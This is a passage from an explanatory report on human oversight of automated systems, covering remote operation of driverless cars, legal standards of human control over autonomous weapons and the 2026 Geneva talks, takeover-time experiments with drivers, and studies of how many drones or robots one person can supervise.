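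California's Department of Motor Vehicles distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, much as J3016 does. Companies must train both groups, and remote drivers must hold a licence for the class of vehicle. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket. Under the same law, when emergency officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Regulators can also restrict a whole fleet, as they did when they took Waymo's cars off the state's freeways in November 2026.

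US federal law mostly deals with the vehicle. Federal officials set equipment standards, collect crash reports and can press for recalls, while the states license drivers and write the traffic rules. Federal law has no counterpart to the German supervisor or the British operator. It does not specify whether a driverless car needs a remote assistant, how many cars one assistant may serve, or how quickly the assistant must answer. Some states have filled part of this gap. In Texas, where the Austin car passed the school bus, traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator. This rule makes the owner responsible for the mistake but does not reserve any task for a person.

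### Meaningful human control

The best-known standard in debates about weapons is *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularized in 2013. The standard is meant to rule out nominal human control, such as that of a C-RAM operator who has almost no time to judge a target. Most versions therefore require that the user can predict the weapon's effects, has enough information about the target and its surroundings, and has time to intervene, and that someone can be held accountable.

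In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more precisely, with two conditions. Under "tracking", the system has to respond to the same facts and reasons as the responsible people would. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

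Suppose an officer approves an attack on a military truck, and a family climbs aboard before the drone arrives. If the officer would now refuse but the drone attacks anyway, tracking has failed, even though a person approved the target. A weapon that picks its own target among warships on an empty sea, however, might meet both conditions for meaningful human control. Meaningful human control is therefore a different test from target approval. It is also harder to write into law, because an inspector can more easily check whether someone pressed a button than whether the system responds to an officer's reasons.

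American officials prefer to speak of judgment. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that people exercise judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not control it by hand. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. That flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where slow deliberation could get people killed. But it also leaves the armed force that wants the weapon to decide how much judgment is appropriate in each case.

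### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is American military policy, which the executive can change without Congress. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "fielding" and "target selection" but not "human judgment" or "appropriate levels". When the directive was released, Breaking Defense quoted an official explanation that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

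The directive is more specific about weapon design and testing than about that judgment. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or request more input. Its interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, an obvious concern with swarms.

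The Pentagon classes a weapon as *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them.

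Consider a harder case than the approval of a single truck: a person approves an area or a class of targets, and the drones select the individual target and the moment. The outcome depends on how the officer words the order:

| Order to the drones | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| "Destroy the six tanks in that formation" | Semi-autonomous; the drones may choose when to fire | No |
| "Destroy any tank of this model in the valley before dusk" | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
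| "Destroy any military vehicle in the valley" | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| "Shoot down drones that attack this staffed base, unless I stop you" | Operator-supervised and autonomous | No, if it defends against sudden or mass attacks |

The second order is harder to classify. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not, so the drones have selected the targets, not the officer. The directive still permits the order if the weapon has passed its reviews, and it doesn't require anyone to approve each tank. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Letting the drones decide when to fire doesn't affect the classification, because a semi-autonomous weapon may also decide that.

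The directive has two gaps that matter for swarms. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when they lost communications. The 2023 version omits this rule, although a weapon intended to select new targets by itself in that situation would count as autonomous and normally need review. The directive also does not apply to unarmed platforms. An unarmed scout drone whose software finds a tank and passes the target to an armed drone may therefore escape scrutiny unless officials treat the two as one weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a similar approach, in which the whole chain from detection to strike counts as a weapon system.

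The 2023 directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, but it does not mention human judgment over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the definitions because people routinely confuse the directive's categories. Congress may also intervene, since drafts of its 2027 defence bill include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according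 to LawAI, a legal research institute.

### The Red Cross's proposed limits

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already requires anyone who launches a weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, but the law does not specify how close to the moment of attack a person has to make each judgment. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. If a commander approves an attack in a valley at noon, that judgment may be correct at the time but wrong by the time the weapon strikes.

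The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, wants a treaty with firmer limits. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly. It would limit the rest to "military objectives by nature", which are inherently military things such as tanks. This would rule out targets such as a civilian pickup carrying ammunition, which can be lawful to attack because of its use rather than its nature. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects. Since 2021, it has asked for limits on how long, how widely and in what situations armed forces use the others, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present.

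Under these proposals, an officer could still send drones after any tank in an empty valley before dusk, but not after any armed man or any pickup that the software classified as carrying ammunition. The ICRC would thus let a person approve some classes of target in advance, roughly those where a machine only has to recognise an object and not interpret what somebody is doing.

### The talks in Geneva

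Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The drones in the valley fit that description because a person chose the class of target but not the specific tank. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the draft proposed "context-appropriate human judgment and control" for such weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* shows that in September 2025 delegations were still debating what the phrase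 meant.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report affirms that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. An officer would need those properties to judge in advance how the drones will behave in the valley. The United States also sought flexibility over human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and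 do not require constant direct control. On that reading, the report would allow the officer's order.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met from 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries instead agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument within two years and make recommendations on its legal nature, so a binding protocol remains possible. The agreed text uses the word "elaboration" because some countries rejected "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that compiled press reports. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

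Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones, supported a protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Banner and Backbone found that one press report lists France and Germany among the countries calling for a timetable for binding rules, while another lists them among those that preferred a non-binding text.

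Other totals are larger or smaller because they measure different things. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states ready to move to negotiations.

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. Supporters of a treaty reply, according to Al-Monitor, that law binds states and individuals, not machines, so nobody may be answerable when a machine makes the choice. Russia and the United States are right that the officer in the valley already has legal duties, but existing law doesn't settle how large an area his approval may cover or how long it lasts. A treaty could settle both.

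### Why road law is more detailed

A company chooses the city and class of manoeuvres for a driverless car, and the car decides when to change lanes and which gap to use. The German, British, Californian and new UN rules all allow this. German law makes an exception when the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line. A human supervisor must then approve that particular manoeuvre. By comparison, an American officer does not have to approve a drone's attack on a particular tank.

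The contrast is a little unfair to weapons law. German lawmakers reserved for people the decision to cross a solid line, where a car can wait without causing a crash. They did not reserve emergency braking. A drone that waits for a human decision may lose its target or be shot down, and jamming may prevent it from reaching an operator at all. Bainbridge drew a similar distinction between systems that can simply stop and systems that cannot.

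Differences in secrecy and enforcement probably matter as well. A regulator can test a car on the kind of motorway where it will drive, read its records after a crash and take it off the road. Armed forces do not want opponents to know when their weapons will break off an attack. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's reviews (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell what its officials have accepted as an appropriate level of human judgment.

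## Experiments on drivers and remote staff who must step in

Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to take back control. Waymo's design relies on remote workers who can make sense of an unfamiliar street within seconds. Both arrangements assume that people can do the work left to them. Researchers have tested drivers in well over a hundred experiments but have tested remote staff much less.

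### A takeover in the simulator

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulator had a driver's seat, a wheel, pedals and three screens showing a two-lane motorway. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h while each driver played a game in which a blue box kept changing position. In the hardest version, the driver pressed a button whenever the box returned to where it had been two steps earlier.

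Between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" A crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead. The driver had to stop playing the game, take control, pull out to the left, pass the crash and return to her lane. Each driver did this nine times, with three versions of the game and three levels of traffic, from an empty road to 20 vehicles per kilometre.

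Studies like this measure reaction time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. They judge the quality of control by how hard she brakes, how far she turns the wheel and how low the *time to collision* falls. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 30 metres behind a lorry and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of three seconds.

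Awareness of the scene is harder to measure. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed the same experiment using questionnaires after each takeover and glasses that tracked the drivers' eyes. Neither method is fully reliable, because a driver who never noticed a van beside her may believe she understood the scene, and she can look at a mirror without taking in what it shows.

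Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked and steered harder and came closer to a collision. The harder versions of the game also reduced the time to collision but had no clear effect on braking or steering. Drivers with better awareness responded faster, but how well drivers controlled the car depended more on their spare capacity, meaning how far their abilities exceeded the demands of the moment.

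Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to their preferences:

preferred warning = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who needs three seconds to respond would like about 8.7 seconds of warning. Performance stopped improving once drivers had five or six seconds left after taking control, so a good warning has to allow time to respond and then several more seconds of driving.

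### From seconds to metres

The usual reference for reaction times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 group averages, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

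Comparing conditions within the same studies shows what slows drivers down:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
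| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers take over promptly out of caution.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed that Regulation 157 allows, a car travels 98 metres in the average reaction time of 2.72 seconds. Holding a phone would add about 48 metres. If the driver has ten seconds to take over, an average reaction leaves her about 260 metres and seven seconds, which is more than the five or six seconds that worked well in Delft. But if she takes six seconds to react, she has only four left. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe warning time, because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver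 who has fallen asleep. Some studies also left out people who never responded, which makes the averages look better than they should.

A car that lets its driver sleep would need to give much more notice. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* gave 30 seconds' notice and began by raising the driver's seat from a reclining position.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a more recent review of 51 studies, disagrees with Zhang and colleagues' 2019 review on two points. It links urgent requests to takeover times 36.7% longer, whereas the 2019 review found that urgency made drivers faster. It also links heavy traffic to times 10.8% shorter, whereas the 2019 review found that traffic slowed drivers down. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (2026), a simulator study of 51 drivers,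 also found quicker takeovers in denser traffic. Drivers may be more alert when there are more cars around.

The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because a fast takeover can still be a poor one. In the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more drifting within the lane and somewhat more crashes. The Delft drivers also handled the car more roughly in traffic. If regulators rewarded carmakers for the fastest driver reactions, they could encourage drivers to take the wheel before looking around.

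In the 2026 study, the 25 experienced drivers kept the car steadier than the 26 novices. This is only indirect support for Bainbridge's argument that taking over requires practised skill, because Bainbridge was worried about people losing that skill and the novices never had it. Testing for such a loss would mean following the same drivers for years.

### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 review used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat the same emergency for every driver without hurting anyone. Differences between conditions in a simulator may well hold on the road, but the exact takeover times are less certain to.

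The Delft drivers faced nine takeovers in one session and knew that more were coming, whereas takeovers in real driving can be rare. Since drivers respond about a second faster the second time, an average over repeated trials is likely to understate how long someone would take after months without a request. The automated stretches in Delft also lasted no more than a minute, too short for anyone to become seriously bored or drowsy.

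A simulator cannot reproduce real danger. Drivers who know that a crash cannot hurt them might react more slowly than they would on a real road, or try manoeuvres they would never risk there.

The absence of crashes is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The Delft study had 466 usable takeovers. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in 466 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 466, or one in 155. That crash rate would be far too high for a feature that millions of people use. The evidence is weaker still because the same people did several takeovers each, so the trials were not fully independent.

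### Takeovers on real roads

Recordings from ordinary driving avoid some of these problems. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. Each 20-second clip combines video of the road with data on the car's motion, the driver's inputs and the state of the system. After they removed takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights, 6,206 remained in which the driver had been keeping to a lane or following another car.

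Many of these drivers took over without being asked to, deciding for themselves when the system needed correcting. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on, although typically less than a tenth of a second before it switched off.

Wang and Zhou also studied what prompted drivers to take over. They used the drivers' braking after takeovers to model how a person would normally respond to the car ahead, then compared this with what the assistance had just been doing. The more the closing speed, relative to the size of the gap, exceeded the model's prediction, the more likely a takeover became. This suggests that drivers step in partly because the car brakes later than they would, but the measure only slightly improved predictions of when they would step in.

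In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five. Successful braking can produce the same pattern. For example, a car may be 30 metres behind a lorry and travelling 10 metres per second faster when its driver starts braking at a steady 2 metres per second squared. If the lorry keeps its speed, the time to collision first drops from 3 seconds to about 2.2, because the gap shrinks proportionally faster than the difference in speed. It then rises, and after five seconds the car matches the lorry's speed with 5 metres to spare. The 78.5% figure therefore shows that danger often continues after a person takes control, but it doesn't show that the person handled it badly.

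Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 critical events and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. The recordings do not show which component was at fault, but they are good evidence that the driver and the car share the work of perception, since drivers were responding to vehicles that the recorded data had missed or misplaced.

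The recordings are also biased. Wang and Zhou used logs from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that enthusiasts can add to their cars. (In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot only recorded while the car's factory system drove.) Many of the drives came from openpilot's user community, and people who volunteer their driving data may be more attentive than most. Every clip contains a takeover, so the collection cannot be used to measure how often drivers should have taken over but didn't.

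Warnings from production cars can also come much later than those in simulators. In tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars that failed to stay in their lane warned the driver only about half a second before leaving it. None of the 520 group averages in the 2019 review was that fast. Drivers of either car who waited for the warning would almost certainly be too late, so they have to watch the road all the time.

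### Watching the car drive

Fitts and colleagues and Bainbridge thought people were bad at the kind of constant watching that the road requires. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare Level 2 driving with driving by hand. People looked away from the road more when the system was on, by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished.

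The evidence on phones and other distractions was less consistent. Drivers in simulators did many more tasks unrelated to driving when the system was on, but there were only three such groups. The road studies together showed no clear difference, but researchers rode along in many of those cars, and drivers are less likely to look at their phones when someone is observing them.

Overall, supervising the system took about as much mental work as driving, which counts against the simple idea that supervisors stop paying attention because they have nothing to do. In one 60-minute simulator study, people using Level 2 assistance responded more slowly to a test signal after 40 minutes, which is close to Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective monitoring. But in a study on real roads, responses got faster as the drive went on.

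Month-long studies are better at showing how habits form. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two that IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo with Level 2 assistance. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often when the assistance was on. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

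The second study tested driver monitoring. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. At that time, the car checked their attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If the car detected none, it showed a reminder, then added louder and more visible alerts, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

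The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalations became 64% less frequent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence the reminder with a nudge of the wheel. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings. (The system was not always right about them: in about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.)

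These drivers answered reminders faster and seldom let them escalate, so they were improving by the system's measure, but they were paying less attention. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should be harder to fool with a nudge, but it may have a similar weakness, since a person can look at the road while thinking about something else. A fair test would measure whether drivers notice a hazard as well as whether they stop the alarm.

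Only 14 people took part, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The direction of the change is still convincing because it appeared in everyday driving, where nobody asked the drivers to behave in a particular way. Such habits can be fatal, as in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking away from the road.

Interviews can cover longer periods of use and reveal people's reasons. Nordhoff's *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. Drivers switched the system off when it steered erratically, when they expected it to fail, or when they thought a road unsuitable. Some did so because passengers were uneasy or other drivers were getting angry. A simulator study with a single request and a single obstacle would miss most of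 these reasons. People supervising a real car predict what the software will do and consider other people's feelings, which they hardly have to do when driving alone by hand.

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) re-examined 99 of the interviews to see whether users felt safer when the car behaved as they wanted. They often did, but some felt safe even when it braked or changed lanes in ways they disagreed with, so asking users how safe they feel is a poor substitute for measuring safety.

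The researchers recruited these users through social media, where enthusiasts are easy to find. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its 17 participants had all used Full Self-Driving for at least six months. The study therefore left out people who had tried it, been frightened and given up. Interviews also rely on people's own reports of their attention. Nordhoff asked drivers whether they were "fully attentive and alert at all times", and the Tesla drivers in the month-long study might well have said yes.

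### Driving from a distance

Remote drivers have to cope with latency. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), people steered a vehicle over a real wireless network with a games-console wheel and pedals. The video took about 300 milliseconds to arrive and the commands about 100, so even an operator who reacted instantly would have responded to an event about 400 milliseconds late. The researchers then raised the command delay to as much as 500 milliseconds, for a total of about 800.

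The one-way latency figures that companies gave Senator Markey understate the delay a remote driver would face, because she has to wait for signals to travel both ways. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car travels 1.8 metres in 0.4 seconds and 3.6 metres in 0.8 seconds.

The car's own machinery can add more delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a trial on a 5G mobile network in which the steering usually responded quickly but could lag by as much as 750 milliseconds. The researchers judged their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). Tesla's limit is within that range, but the researchers based their judgement on an analysis of the steering data, not on how often remote drivers hit things, so it gives only modest support for any particular speed.

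*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that a steady delay is easier to cope with than a changing one. A remote driver can learn to turn slightly early to offset a fixed delay, but cannot plan for one that keeps varying. An average latency may therefore leave out the most important information, which is how much the delay varies. A connection that always takes 250 milliseconds could be easier to drive over than one that averages 150 but sometimes takes 600.

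Remote drivers also make mistakes on real streets. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. The researchers sorted these by severity and concluded that remote drivers need training aimed at the weaknesses they found. The interventions show that a person who can drive may still struggle to do it through a screen, but judging how risky remote driving is would also require knowing the distance driven.

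Remote driving is difficult partly because the driver has to take over control and later hand it back. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that the remote driver first assesses the situation, then drives past the problem, brings the car to a safe state, asks it to resume driving itself, and watches until the connection ends. She therefore has to take over as a Level 3 driver does, but without having been in the car beforehand.

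A remote driver may not make all the decisions. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) includes a version of remote driving in which the car proposes a path and displays it over the camera picture, and the operator steers along it by hand. The roles are reversed when a remote assistant draws a path for the car to drive.

### Advising from a distance

Latency matters less to a remote assistant, who mainly needs to understand the scene quickly and correctly. The closest measurement of this comes from a laboratory study of drivers published in 2017 by Lu, Coster and de Winter. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving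 at 20 seconds.

A remote assistant can probably recognise a bus at a glance, but judging whether it is safe or legal to pass the bus may depend on what has happened over the past ten seconds. Waymo's average response time of "a matter of seconds" would be plenty for recognising the bus but perhaps not for judging whether to pass it. The tool that lets assistants rewind the video could help if they feel free to take the time to use it.

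Assistance may be easier to learn than remote driving. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presents an interface where the operator gives commands and the vehicle carries them out. It argues that staff can switch between vehicles without learning how each one handles, though they still have to choose the right command.

The work also gets harder as the number of cars grows. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people help automated cars through roadworks, with up to four cars asking for help at once. Each participant tried three methods of showing a car where to go, so differences between people could not be mistaken for differences between the methods.

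If one assistant receives four requests at once and takes 20 seconds to answer each, the fourth car waits a minute before the assistant looks at its street. The assistant can hurry, which might cause mistakes, or let the car block the road. A company could hire more people or improve the software so that fewer requests arrive. To choose between these options, it would need to know how trained staff's errors over a full shift increase with the number of waiting cars, which a laboratory session with 23 people cannot establish.

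Another demand is watching several directions at once. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people at Cranfield University in England watched for hazards through four camera views, either from a simulated car among eight other vehicles or from a drone among fourteen others. They wore a vest that could vibrate to show where a hazard was. They only had to observe and report, so their task was closer to a remote assistant's than to a remote driver's. But none had to make a decision that a car would act on, and all were postgraduates or research staff aged 24 to 35.

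No published experiment seems to have tested how the wording of a car's question affects the answer. The Austin case suggests that it might. A single question covered both the bus and its signals, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A worker who was sure about one part might have answered without checking the other. That is only a guess about what went wrong, but it would cost a company little to test. It could show its staff the same recorded scenes, ask half of them the combined question and the other half two separate questions, then count the wrong answers that would have sent the car past the bus. The hard part would be including enough ordinary requests that staff did not expect a school bus.

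## Experiments and field trials with people supervising swarms

Someone supervising several drones, like a remote assistant with four cars waiting, can help only one at a time. How many drones she can manage depends on how long each can operate without her and how much of her time it takes when it needs help.

### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once "fan-out". They estimate it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress after the operator turns to something else. *Interaction time* is how long the operator must then spend on it. (Olsen and Goodrich write "interaction effort", because most of it is thinking and not pressing buttons.)

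fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone can search by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. While one drone searches, she has time to deal with four others, so she can run 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. If she also has to wait 15 seconds for each drone's video to load, each drone takes 30 seconds, and she can run only 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3. If she must then spend another 30 seconds checking whether the drone has found a lawful target, she can run only 60 ÷ 60 + 1 = 2. The drones are the same in all three cases, so nobody can say how many a person can supervise without specifying what she has to do for each one.

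The estimate is probably optimistic. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more to remember. An operator who distrusts the robots will also step in sooner, which shortens the neglect time. They suggest a direct test: adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots.

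The formula suits drones that work separately. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who built on the idea of fan-out, state that they assume their robots perform independent tasks. In a swarm, one 15-second order might set 50 drones searching for a minute. If each swarm is treated as one robot, the formula implies that an operator can run five swarms, or 250 drones. With 100 drones in each swarm, she could run 500. She is limited by the number of separate problems she has to handle rather than the number of drones. Coordination can also make extra robots take more of the operator's attention. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing a box, where the operator has to keep switching between them to hold it straight.

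Fan-out also assumes that a robot does worse the longer the operator ignores it, but a swarm that is still settling after an order may do better if left alone.

### Laboratory studies of watching and stepping in

The experiment in the survey by Kolling and colleagues showed that people can learn to predict simple swarm behaviour, but they also need to know when to act. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) links the timing of a new order to how accurately a swarm keeps its direction and how well it holds together. The survey suggests that software could use these two measures and the time since the last order to estimate whether the swarm is ready for another. An interface could then advise the operator to wait.

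Operators can tell more easily when a single robot needs help than when a swarm does. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a robot explore by itself and took over when they thought it needed help. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping. One user with more practice waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Such signs are less reliable in a swarm, where a few drones may be pausing or turning back at any moment for good reasons.

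Operators can still help by intervening. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of 16 real search missions, reports that operators redirected robots to cover more ground and helped them across difficult terrain. One operator drove a robot manually because he could go faster than its software allowed.

An operator supervising many robots may not notice which one needs help. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained software on the choices people made when supervising only a few robots. In a larger fleet, the software then picked the robot the person would probably have chosen, and the person took over its controls. The operator no longer has to search the fleet, but she also no longer chooses which robot to attend to.

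Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. The first 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones per clip, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16.

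Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy. But a swarm of a given size tended to feel harder after a slightly larger one than after a slightly smaller one, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones and rose when it shrank by eight, while the differences in workload largely disappeared. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers might use a large change to relieve an operator's leftover strain. That seems premature, because the effects were modest and some participants said large jumps made them panic. Participants also only had to perceive the swarm, not give it orders, and in a real swarm, software could often report a missing drone automatically.

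Giving the machine more of the work seems to free the operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot remotely. They did many more sums, and did slightly better on them, with a more autonomous control scheme. Only a few people took part, and spare attention does not guarantee that an operator will catch the automation's mistakes.

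### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest published trials come from DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. Between 2017 and 2021, two teams of contractors took swarms of small drones and ground robots to mock towns where American soldiers train for urban fighting. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their own team, led by Raytheon BBN, at the last of six exercises and concluded that one person could supervise a swarm of that size and variety.

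The commander stood in an upstairs room with no view of the vehicles. A virtual-reality headset showed a model of the town, with an icon for each vehicle and each thing the vehicles had found. The commander could order a "tactic", such as inspecting the outside of a building. A program called the dispatcher usually chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. The team had also prepared a mission plan, and the commander started each phase with a signal. In a comparison published by Oregon State University, Adams likened the job to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

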